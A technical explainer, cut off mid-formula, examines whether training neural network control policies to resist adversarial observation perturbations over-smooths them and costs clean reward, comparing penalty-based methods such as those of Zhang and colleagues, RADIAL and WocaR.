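# Adversarial robustness and clean performance in neural network policies: does robustness training over-smooth the policy?

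## Policies, perturbed observations and what over-smoothing would mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train systems that make long sequences of decisions, such as controllers for legged robots and players of video games. The training produces a policy, a function that takes an observation of the current situation and returns an action. This function is now usually a neural network, and a change to the input that a person would hardly notice can completely change a neural network's output. A small error in a robot's joint readings, or faint noise on a game screen, may be enough to make a good policy fail.

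Researchers have developed training methods that make policies resist such changes, but the resulting policies often earn less reward than ordinary ones when nobody interferes with their input. One common explanation is that the training makes the policy too smooth. A resistant policy has to take similar actions for similar inputs, but some tasks require very different actions in very similar situations. For example, a car heading for a post has to pass it on the left or the right, and averaging the two would steer it into the post. There are other explanations, and distinguishing between them requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

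### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, which for a robot means the positions and velocities of its parts. The policy π receives an observation of the state and selects an action a, such as a torque for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and returns a reward r. A deterministic policy outputs one action for each observation, while a stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the system samples one.

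The aim of training is a high return, the sum of rewards into the future with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Published test results, however, are usually the undiscounted total reward over one episode, a single run of the task from start to finish.

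*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) gives the standard definitions of two further functions, which describe how good a situation is. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses every action. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return from s when the first action is a and the policy chooses all the later ones. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and an asterisk marks its functions, V\* and Q\*. The gap V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is the expected return lost by taking action a in state s when all later actions are optimal.

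### The perturbation budget and the clean cost

In many benchmark tasks, the observation is the state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add an adversary that replaces the true state s with a false one. The policy acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. They give the example of a car that plans its route using satellite positioning. If the reported position is slightly off, a route that would be safe from that position can run the car into a wall.

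An adversary without limits could erase the observation, so researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it may make at each step. Zhang and colleagues apply this limit to each number in the observation separately, which keeps the perturbed observation within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the true state. For Atari games, where the observation is the screen image with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they set ε = 1/255, which is one step of brightness per pixel and too small to see. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they set ε = 0.075 on normalised readings. Normalising usually means dividing each reading by its standard deviation, so the adversary can change every joint angle and velocity by up to 7.5 per cent of its standard deviation. This value has become a convention. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) also uses 0.075 for Hopper, with 0.05 for the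 two-legged Walker2d and 0.15 for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. A larger ε for one robot than for another does not necessarily mean a harsher test, since the robots differ in how much error they tolerate.

The clean return is the total reward a policy collects with true observations; many papers call it the natural or nominal return. The attacked return is the total reward the same policy collects while an adversary perturbs its observations. The clean drop of a method is the fall in clean return compared with ordinary training of the same algorithm on the same task. It can be negative, and Zhang and colleagues found some tasks in which the hardened policy had a higher clean return than the ordinary one.

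Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, report results for Hopper. Ordinary training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm) reached a clean return of 3081. Training against the strongest adversary they could compute reached 2101, which is 980, or 32 per cent, lower. The ordinary policy's attacked return varied widely with the attack. It was 2923 under random noise, 1763 under an attack that looks for the observation that changes the action most, and 79 under a learned attack, in which an adversary is trained by reinforcement learning against that one fixed policy. The hardened policy scored 1032 under the same learned attack. All of these figures use a budget of 0.075, so an attacked return is hard to interpret without knowing the attack as well as the budget.

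Methods for making a policy robust differ in how they account for the adversary. Adversarial training runs the ordinary algorithm on perturbed observations. Worst-case training maximises the return against the strongest adversary the perturbation budget allows. A smoothness penalty leaves the observations unchanged and adds a term to the training objective that penalises the largest change in action that a perturbation within the budget can cause. The most direct method limits how fast the action can change with the observation, and for this method the performance lost to smoothness can be calculated.

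### What a ceiling on the rate of change costs

A policy has a Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of observations x and y,

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

The double bars denote the distance between actions on the left and between observations on the right. The smallest L for which the inequality holds is the policy's Lipschitz constant, which for a function of one variable is its steepest slope. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) explains that, for stochastic policies, training often limits the gradient of the action's log-probability instead.

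A small L helps robustness because an adversary who can move the observation by ε can move the action by at most Lε. With L = 4 and ε = 0.05, no attack can shift the action by more than 0.2. The attack budget and the bound must measure distance between observations in the same way, which matters for images. A budget of 1/255 per pixel on an 84-by-84 image allows a Euclidean distance of up to 84/255, or about 0.33, so a bound stated for Euclidean distance must use that value as ε.

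The same inequality limits what the policy can do when nobody interferes. Take two states a distance d apart whose best actions differ by Δ. Call the policy's errors at the two states e₁ and e₂, meaning the distances between the action it takes and the best one. To get from the first best action to the second, one can go by way of the policy's own two actions, and no detour is shorter than the direct route:

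Δ ≤ e₁ + Ld + e₂.

The errors therefore sum to at least Δ − Ld, and the larger of them is at least

(Δ − Ld)/2.

Suppose the best actions at two states 0.1 apart are −1 and +1, full torque in opposite directions, so Δ = 2. A policy with L = 4 can change its action by at most 0.4 between the two states, so it misses at least one of the best actions by at least (2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.8. It can split the error evenly by outputting −0.2 and +0.2, or get one state exactly right and miss the other by 1.6. Getting both right would require a bound of at least 20. This argument does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network under the same bound faces the same limit.

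If the best action is instead +1 at both states, then Δ = 0 and the limit disappears, because a policy that always outputs +1 is right everywhere and has a slope of zero. More generally, smoothness does not reduce performance wherever the best action changes no faster than the bound allows. This may be common. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) expect a little image noise to hardly change the best move in the video game Pong. But in their other example, swinging a pendulum upright, the best policy reverses its torque across a sharp boundary.

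Over-smoothing is a loss of clean performance that occurs because the policy must take similar actions in nearby states whose best actions differ. A policy with low sensitivity is not necessarily over-smoothed, even if its return is also low, because the low return may have another cause.

The limit concerns errors of action, and there is a further step from those to lost reward. A standard identity gives the step exactly. The return that a policy π loses against the optimal one, starting from s₀, is

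V\*(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)) ],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that π itself produces. An error of 0.8 counts for little if the neighbouring actions are nearly as good, or if the policy seldom visits that part of the state space. In the example, a slope of 4 takes a distance of 0.5 to climb from −1 to +1, so the damage can be confined to a strip of that width around the switching point. A robot that crosses the strip once per episode may lose almost nothing, while one that has to balance inside it may lose a good deal.

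*Near Optimality of Lipschitz and Smooth Policies in Controlled Diffusions* (2024) gives a theoretical result consistent with this. It proves that Lipschitz policies can approximate any standard policy for a broad class of continuous systems driven by random noise, and it examines when their cost is close to optimal. However, the approximation may need a very large L, which can let an adversary change the policy's actions substantially with a small perturbation. The practical question is how much return a policy can achieve with L small enough to protect it.

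Le Lan and colleagues prove that a continuous deterministic policy with a discrete set of actions must take the same action everywhere on a connected state space. Smooth networks can still play games with discrete actions because, in practice, the network outputs a score for each action, and the system either takes the action with the highest score or draws one at random with probabilities computed from the scores. The scores can vary smoothly while the highest-scoring action changes abruptly where two scores cross. A bound on how fast the scores change therefore still allows sharp switching, but it makes the preference between the two actions weak near the crossing point, which does harm when the system draws its actions at random.

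Smoothness does not have to be uniform. *L2C2* (2022), which introduced a penalty of the same name, argues that the bound on how sharply the action can change with the state should be small where the task requires steadiness and large where a small change in state should make the action jump. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) also prefers local limits because smoothing across the whole state space makes the policy less expressive. These limits are difficult to set because nobody knows in advance where the action should jump.

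### Four causes of a clean cost

When a hardened policy earns less than an ordinary one, over-smoothing is one possible cause. At least three others produce the same symptom.

The network may be too small. A policy that acts well and also keeps its actions steady around every state it meets is harder to represent than one that only acts well, so a network with enough parameters for ordinary training may not have enough for both.

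Training may also settle on a poor policy even if the network can represent one that is both strong and resistant. Li and colleagues argue that this happens in worst-case training. Gradient methods stop where no small adjustment improves the objective, and in their analysis the strongest adversary creates separate local optima, many of them poor. In a toy problem they study, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution that gradient steps could not escape.

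Finally, the adversary may be so strong that caution is the right response. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow bridge on the way to a goal. If an adversary can completely scramble the agent's observations during the crossing, no amount of training makes the crossing safe, and staying away is sensible if there is anywhere else to go. In the paper's gridworld, where the adversary disturbs the agent's movements instead of its observations, the policy computed for the worst case never takes the path to the goal. Zhang and colleagues give a smaller example with three states and an adversary that passes one state off as another. The policy that is optimal without interference gets no reward under this adversary, while a policy that picks actions at random gets some. The random policy is as smooth as a policy can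 be, even without any smoothness constraint, because its action probabilities are the same in every state.

The table uses the definitions to show how an experimenter might tell these causes apart. This reasoning is not an established test, and each column assumes that the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Cause of the clean cost | Where the return is lost | Looser bound or weaker penalty | Larger network | Another training path |
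|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-smoothing | Near boundaries where the best action changes quickly | Restores it | No help at the same bound | No help at the same smoothness |
| Network too small | Wherever the task needs fine distinctions | Restores part, by easing the load | Restores it | Little help |
| Training stalls | Anywhere; whole skills may be missing | May help, by making training easier | Uncertain | Higher return at the same robustness |
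| Adversary too strong | Around risky passages, including long detours to avoid them | No help while the adversary keeps its strength | No help | No help against the same adversary |

Loosening the bound is the easiest of these experiments to run, but it gives the weakest evidence. With a loose enough bound, the method becomes ordinary training, and the loss in clean performance disappears whatever its cause. Barbara and colleagues tested different bounds in Pong, where the maximum score is 21. Their best policies scored 17.5 with a bound of 5 and 20.2 with a bound of 20. Reduced over-smoothing could explain the improvement, but the tightly bounded policies also learned more slowly, and the researchers acknowledge that those with a bound of 5 may not have finished training.

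The nominal bound on a network's slope can also mislead. Some ways of building a bounded network keep its actual slope far below the bound. One common construction in the same study had a bound of 20 and a measured slope of about 6. A better construction may then restore the return under the same bound by letting the policy be steeper, and anyone looking only at the bound would wrongly rule out over-smoothing. The comparison must therefore use the trained policy's actual slope. It should also hold the number of parameters steady, as Barbara and colleagues did for the pendulum by giving their bounded networks 21 units per layer and the ordinary ones 32.

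Policies that are about equally smooth can perform very differently. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two smoothing methods on Hopper that left the policy about equally sensitive to noise. With PPO as the base algorithm, one method had a clean return of 3002 and the other 1878, against 2658 without smoothing. The better method penalises changes of action only along the path the robot travels, and they suggest that restraining the policy in every direction at once causes the harm.

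The experiments also varied the timing of the penalty. On the four-legged Ant, with a different base algorithm, a penalty that rose steadily from zero gave a clean return of 4251, while a constant penalty of the same average strength gave 3129. The resulting motions were about equally smooth, scoring 0.557 and 0.532 respectively. So a good part of the return lost under the constant penalty came from constraining the policy early in training, not from its final smoothness. However, these experiments measured jerkiness and the response to random noise, not adversarial attacks, and a policy that changes little under random noise can still change sharply in a direction that an adversary could find.

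Li and colleagues' results are the closest available to the last column of the table under real attacks. They replaced the adversary that lowers the return most with one that changes the policy's action probabilities most, and kept the same perturbation budget. On Hopper, the clean return was about 75 per cent higher than with worst-case training, and the lowest return across six attacks was about 4 per cent higher. If the caution of the policy from worst-case training had been the best possible response to a worst-case adversary, no other policy should have beaten it under attack. The result therefore suggests that the policy was cautious because training stalled, not because the adversary was too strong to counter, though six attacks are only a sample of what the budget permits.

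Over-smoothing and justified caution are the hardest pair to separate because they can produce identical policies. In the earlier example, two states 0.1 apart have best actions −1 and +1. If the budget is 0.1, the adversary can make either state look exactly like the other. Even a policy of unlimited steepness must then choose an action from an observation that may come from either state, and a compromise near zero may be best. If the budget is 0.02, the observations that can come from one state are at least 0.06 away from those that can come from the other. A policy with a slope of about 33 could then be right at both states under every permitted attack, so a method that holds the slope to 4 loses return unnecessarily. A continuous task will always have some states within ε of a switching boundary, where an attack can make the best action ambiguous. How much of the loss in clean return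 is avoidable depends on how much time a good policy has to spend in those states.

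## From training on attacks to penalising changes of action, 2017 to 2022

### The first attacks and the first defence

By 2017 researchers knew that a tiny change to a photograph could make an image classifier mislabel it, and several groups tested whether policies had the same weakness. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for Atari games with the fast gradient sign method. This method uses one gradient calculation per frame to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would do more to turn the network away from its preferred action, then shifts the pixel in that direction by the maximum amount allowed. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the value function to guide the search for a perturbation. Behzadan and Munir (2017) showed that an attacker does not need access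 to the policy, because perturbations computed on one network often work on another.

The natural defence was adversarial training. Kos and Song tried it on Pong with the single-step attack, and Behzadan and Munir tried it on several Atari games in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017). In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Behzadan and Munir's training raised the return under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a clear defeat. Pattanaik and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack that takes several gradient steps. It uses the critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a) during training, to find a false observation that leads to a bad action. But they mostly tested changes in the environment rather than perturbed observations.

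In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training more severely. They trained PPO policies under a critic attack at either half or all of the training steps, then ran five attacks on each finished policy. On Hopper, ordinary training gave a clean return of 3168 and a lowest return under attack of 734. Attacking half of the training steps reduced these to 174 and 42, and attacking every step reduced them to 6 and 4. The standard Hopper task gives a point for each step the robot stays upright, so a return of 6 means it fell almost at once. Training with half of the steps attacked also reduced the clean return on Walker2d from 4620 to −11, and on Humanoid, a simulated human body, from 5271 to 234.

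Failure to learn explains this collapse better than over-smoothing, a network that was too small or an adversary that was too strong. An over-smoothed policy should be hard to disturb, but the Hopper policy with a clean return of 174 lost 76 per cent of it under the strongest attack, close to the ordinary policy's loss of 77 per cent. The network was large enough, because the same network reached a clean return of 3523 and an attacked return of 1403 when Zhang and colleagues trained it with a smoothness penalty. That second policy scored 3666 under the critic attack, so a policy could counter an adversary of the kind used in training.

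The attack used in training may have contributed. PPO learns V(s) but not Q(s, a), so the attack searched for the false observation with the lowest estimated value. This pushed the robot's readings towards those that come before a fall, whatever the robot was doing. Zhang and colleagues point out that this attack does not match its purpose, since an observation with a low value need not cause a bad action in the true state. The attack was enough to ruin the training even though it was fairly weak. The ordinary Hopper policy still had a return of 1799 under it, more than twice its return under the strongest attack.

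Adversarial training did less damage with other algorithms, though it helped little. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a deterministic policy from stored past experience. With all steps attacked, its clean return on Hopper fell from 3302 to 973 and its attacked return from 606 to 24. On a simple pendulum-balancing task, its clean return stayed at the maximum of 1000, but its attacked return fell from 92 to 82. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In Pong, adversarial training halved its clean score from 21 to 10.1, and its attacked score remained at −21. Behzadan and Munir's improvement to −5 did not hold under an attack with ten gradient steps.

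### A decision process with false observations

Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers had borrowed a defence from image classification without working out what problem it solved. They defined a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a set B(s) of false observations that the adversary may show when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one member of this set for each state, and the policy draws its action from π(a | ν(s)).

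For a fixed policy, the worst case is a standard problem. The adversary's choice of a false observation can be treated as an action, and the policy's reward with its sign reversed as the adversary's reward. The strongest adversary is then the optimal policy of an ordinary Markov decision process. This is why reinforcement learning can train an attack. The policy's value under the strongest adversary, written W(s) here, satisfies

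W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) E[ r + γW(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. Starting from any guess for W and applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the true value.

Finding the best policy is harder, as a three-state example in the paper's appendix shows. In each of the states S₁, S₂ and S₃, one action stays in the current state and the other moves to the next state in a circle. Leaving S₁, staying in S₂ or staying in S₃ earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. (Some of the transitions printed in the appendix clash with its rewards, but these rules reproduce all the values it gives.) The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 after discounting.

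Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃, which is worth 100 from every state. An adversary that can show any state as any other reduces this to zero. It shows S₂ when the true state is S₁, so the policy stays, and it shows S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃, so the policy moves on. The adversary can do the same to any deterministic policy whose action depends on the observation, so the only deterministic policies left are those that ignore what they observe.

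| Policy under the strongest adversary | Value from S₁ | Value from S₂ | Value from S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy in every state, whereas in an ordinary decision process such a policy always exists. Another random policy, which stays with probability 0.9 whatever it observes, does better than the coin flip from all three states, earning about 61, 66 and 63.

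The example also proves that a single best policy need not exist. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, as "always stay" does, so it must stay with certainty in both. But the adversary can show S₁ in either state, so the policy must stay with certainty after observing S₁ too. It then earns nothing from S₁, where the coin flip earns 50. Improving the value of one state lowers the value of another, so someone has to decide how much each starting state counts. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for other definitions of optimality or policies that use the history of observations.

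Clean return falls here because the adversary is strong, not because the policy is too smooth. The robot and Atari benchmarks allow only small perturbations, so most states remain distinguishable and a good policy may be able to keep most of its return.

### How much return a change of action can cost

If an attack barely changes the policy's actions, it should barely change the return. Zhang and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound that uses the total variation distance D between two probability distributions. For discrete actions, D is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no actions in common. If a policy goes left with probability 0.60 after one observation and 0.59 after another, and otherwise goes right, its two action distributions have D = 0.01.

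The constant in the published bound was slightly wrong. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Their corrected bound is

J(π) − J(π under attack) ≤ [2 R_max / (1 − γ)²] × E[D],

where J is the expected discounted return, R_max is the largest absolute reward in a single step, and D compares the action distributions with and without the attack. The original used the largest D in any state. The new version averages D over the states that the policy visits without an attack, which is closer to what the training code computes.

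The square in the denominator comes from two factors of 1/(1 − γ). One counts the steps at which an attack can change the action, and the other measures how much later reward a single wrong action might lose. The bound assumes the worst case for both.

This makes the bound very weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is 2/0.0001 = 20,000. The uncorrected constant was 19,802, so the error matters little here. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the return by more than 200. An average distance of 0.01 already gives a bound of 20,000 × 0.01 = 200, which adds no information. For a policy that draws a single action from a Gaussian distribution, moving the mean by 2.5 per cent of a standard deviation produces this distance. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the average distance would have to be at most 0.0005.

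The bound therefore gives a reason to reduce D, but it does not guarantee the robustness that such training achieves in practice. It also does not limit how much clean return is lost. A policy that ignores its observations has D = 0 and loses nothing under attack, however little it earns. If training only reduced D, any such policy would be optimal, so training must also maximise the ordinary reward, and the weight on the penalty determines the balance between the two.

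### From the bound to a smoothness penalty

PPO policies for robots usually draw the action from a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the spread Σ is the same in every state. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for such distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, another measure of how much two distributions differ. A standard inequality gives D ≤ √(KL/2), so a small divergence ensures a small distance. When two Gaussians have the same spread, every term of the divergence that does not involve the means cancels, which leaves

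KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

With one action of standard deviation σ, this is the squared change in the mean divided by 2σ². The penalty takes the largest value that any permitted observation ŝ can produce and adds it up over the states visited in training:

penalty = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

Training minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus this penalty times a weight κ. The robot learns from undisturbed experience, unlike in adversarial training.

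Because the penalty squares the change in action, it strongly favours gradual changes over sharp switches, which can encourage over-smoothing. Suppose the best action jumps from −1 to +1 at a boundary, the budget is 0.05, and the robot visits states on both sides equally often. A policy with an abrupt jump incurs the full penalty in a strip 0.1 wide, where an attack can reverse the action. A policy that climbs evenly from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.5 incurs a penalty in a wider strip, but an attack can change its action by only 0.2 there. When the squared changes are added up, the gradual policy's penalty is only about 5 per cent of the abrupt policy's. Training will keep the sharp switch only if the gradual policy loses more in reward than it saves in penalty.

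DDPG needs a different form because its policy is deterministic, so any two different actions have D = 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues imagine adding a little Gaussian noise to each action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖, and they penalise its largest value. This penalty is not squared, so the preference for ramps is much milder. In the same example, the gradual policy's penalty is 55 per cent of the abrupt policy's.

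For DQN, D is 0 if the perturbed observation leaves the highest-scoring action in place and 1 if it does not. Such an all-or-nothing quantity has no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the scores themselves. With a\* the highest-scoring action for the true observation, it is

penalty = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }.

The inner part is the largest lead that another action can gain over a\* within the budget. If an attack can put another action ahead by 0.1, the term is 0.1. Once a\* keeps a lead of at least c under every permitted attack, the term stays at −c and no longer affects training. This sloping, then flat shape is called a hinge. It penalises switching actions near visited states, but does not limit how steeply the scores change as long as a\* keeps that lead. Because a\* comes from the network's current scores, the hinge can also entrench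 a wrong action.

All three forms require a search for the worst ŝ. For the Gaussian penalty, an ordinary gradient search cannot start from s, because the change of action and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues used two solutions. One adds random noise to the gradient steps, which lets the search leave s but may miss the worst observation. The other, convex relaxation, calculates bounds layer by layer that the network's output cannot exceed for any permitted observation. Minimising these bounds also limits the true worst case, but they can be loose, so training may penalise changes that no attack could cause.

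They also introduced the penalty gradually. For PPO, the budget rose from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training. DDPG trained without the penalty for the first million steps, half of its total. This schedule may explain part of the advantage over adversarial training. Ahn and colleagues later found that, on Ant, a rising penalty preserved far more clean return than a constant one of the same average strength.

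### Clean and attacked returns in 2020

Each cell in the table gives the clean return, then the lowest return under any of the attacks. The attacks were random noise, the critic attack, a search for the observation that changes the action most, Robust Sarsa, and a combination of the previous two. Robust Sarsa trains a new critic for the finished policy, with an extra term that keeps the critic's estimates steady when the action changes slightly. It then searches for the observation that leads the policy to the action this critic rates lowest.

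| Algorithm and task | Budget ε | Ordinary training | Penalty, noisy gradient search | Penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 / 734 | 3523 / 1403 | 3704 / 1224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4620 / 914 | 4912 / 2468 | 4487 / 2076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 / 884 | 6624 / 6074 | 6401 / 4690 |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1487 / 142 | 2186 / 2007 | 2254 / 1820 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3302 / 606 | 3068 / 1609 | 3128 / 1202 |
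| DDPG, pendulum | 0.3 | 1000 / 92 | 1000 / 423 | 1000 / 1000 |
| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1870 / 790 | 3318 / 1210 | 4540 / 1986 |

The penalty raised the return under attack in every task. The clean return rose in most tasks, most notably on Humanoid, where it went from 5271 to 6624. Repeated runs support the Humanoid result. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 policies with each method, and the penalised ones consistently performed better without an attack.

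Clean return fell slightly in Hopper with DDPG, by 7 or 5 per cent depending on the search method, and in Reacher, where a jointed arm must reach a target with its tip. The Hopper difference could be due to chance. Each DDPG figure comes from the policy with the median return under attack among 11 training runs, and the ordinary policy's return had a standard deviation of 762 between episodes. In Reacher, the attack budget was 1.5 standard deviations of each reading, which can make quite different positions of the arm and target look alike, so a more cautious policy may be the right response.

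The attacked returns also need care, because the search for the largest change of action maximises nearly the same quantity that the penalty minimises, so a policy trained with the penalty should do well against it. On Hopper, the policy trained with the noisy search scored 2997 under that attack but only 1403 under Robust Sarsa. None of the five attacks was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. When Andam and colleagues included such attacks in 2026, the return of a penalised Walker2d policy fell from 6129 without an attack to 401.

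In the Atari games, with attacks limited to one brightness step per pixel, the penalty lowered clean returns only slightly in most cases. It did not lower them in Pong, where both penalised versions scored 21 with and without an attack. In BankHeist, the clean return fell from 1308 to 1245 with the gradient search and 1235 with convex relaxation, while the attacked return rose from 56 to 1006 and 1232 respectively. These networks trained for 6 million frames, whereas most DQN work uses 20 million. Longer training might have changed the ordinary and penalised scores by different amounts.

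The results on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, look more like a real trade-off between clean performance and robustness. Ordinary DQN scored 34.0 without an attack and zero under attack. With the gradient search, the clean score was 33.9, but the score under attack fell to 23.7. Convex relaxation scored 30.0 in both conditions, and the calculation certified that no permitted perturbation could change any of the actions taken. Convex relaxation, the stricter method, lost more clean performance, as over-smoothing would predict.

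RoadRunner shows the opposite. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that ordinary DQN scored 45,527 in this game. The network trained with gradient search scored 34,032, 25 per cent lower. The one trained with convex relaxation scored 44,638, only 2 per cent lower, and also had the higher return under attack. The more robust policy lost less, so robustness itself did not require the larger loss. Training difficulties are a more likely cause, and Zhang and colleagues had changed a setting for this game to help the penalised networks converge.

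### Why a smoother policy may earn more

A constraint on the policy cannot raise the best return possible in principle, so the higher clean returns must come from better learning. At about the same time, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Policy*, used a similar penalty that was meant from the start to improve generalisation, meaning performance in states that the policy did not meet in training. A flexible network can learn to react to accidental features of the states it visited. A smoothness penalty spreads what the network learns in one state to neighbouring states, which helps wherever those states share roughly the same best action.

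This effect should be larger when observations contain many numbers, because there are more irrelevant details to react to. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern, with exceptions. Humanoid and Ant, whose observations have 376 and 111 numbers, both gained, while DDPG's Hopper and Reacher, with 11 each, lost a little. But PPO's Hopper gained despite also having 11, and the largest relative gain came in DDPG's Walker2d, which has only 17.

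The gains were largest where ordinary training had gone badly, a pattern that fits the results at least as well. DDPG's ordinary Walker2d policy scored 1870, while PPO reached 4620 on the same task. On Humanoid, the published PPO settings gave only about 2000, and Zhang and colleagues had to search for new learning rates to bring ordinary PPO up to about 5000. The penalised versions reached their high scores even with the old settings. This suggests that the penalty made training more reliable, so that algorithms settled on poor policies less often. The penalty brought no gain for DDPG on Hopper, where the ordinary policy was already good.

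Neither pattern rules out over-smoothing. A penalty may help a policy learn to walk and still make its steps less precise, and the clean return reflects only the net effect. Removing the penalty late in training and then continuing to train could separate the two effects. If the clean return then rose, the increase would indicate how much the penalty had still been reducing it.

### RADIAL and WocaR

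The smoothness penalty penalises a change of action equally whether or not it does harm. A policy that switches between two equally good actions under attack loses no reward, yet the penalty still discourages the switch. Two later methods take account of the consequences of changing action. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021), and Liang and colleagues introduced WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) in 2022.

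RADIAL calculates how bad the ordinary training loss could become if the observations were perturbed. In PPO, the loss depends on each action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is positive if the action turned out better than the policy's average. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. According to Andam and colleagues, RADIAL uses convex relaxation to find the lowest and highest probability that any permitted observation can give to each action. The loss then uses the lowest probability if the action's advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative.

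For example, suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and a probability of 0.5, which an attack could shift to anything between 0.3 and 0.6. The ordinary loss uses the advantage of 2. RADIAL multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, which gives 1.2. Training can improve this result by raising the lower limit of 0.3, but the upper limit of 0.6 has no effect because a higher probability for a good action does no damage. An action with an advantage of zero contributes nothing, however much its probability changes. RADIAL therefore discourages harmless changes less than the smoothness penalty does, and it should allow a sharper switch between actions at a boundary where both are equally good.

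The weakness is that the advantage measures how much return one action loses if the policy acts undisturbed from then on, but a real attack continues at every later step and takes the robot into states it would not normally visit. Andam and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss that contains RADIAL's term plus the expected distance D used in the earlier bound. D accounts for the change in visited states, which is a reason to combine RADIAL with the smoothness penalty.

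WocaR is meant to deal with these later consequences. Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two routes home. Both avoid the obstacles when nobody interferes, but one passes so close to a bomb that even the slight change an attack causes in a smooth policy's action is enough to hit it. Taking the other route is the better defence, but a penalty on changes of action does not encourage the policy to do so.

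WocaR therefore learns a second critic, which estimates the return under the worst attack. At each recorded transition from s to s′, convex relaxation determines the range of actions that a perturbation could cause in s′. The training target for the critic is

r + γ × (the lowest worst-attack value of any action in that range).

Repeating this over many transitions carries the low value of a vulnerable state back to the states that lead to it. The actions near the bomb get low values, and so does the turn onto that route. The calculation uses experience already collected in ordinary training, so it does not require training an attacker. The estimate tends to be pessimistic because the calculated range may include actions that no attack can cause.

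The policy's loss then adds a term favouring actions with a high value under the worst attack to the ordinary term for clean return, and a weight sets the balance between them. In Walker2d, the resulting policy lowered its body while walking. Some reduction in clean performance from the added term would be justified caution.

WocaR also keeps a smoothness penalty, but multiplies it in each state by

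w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a),

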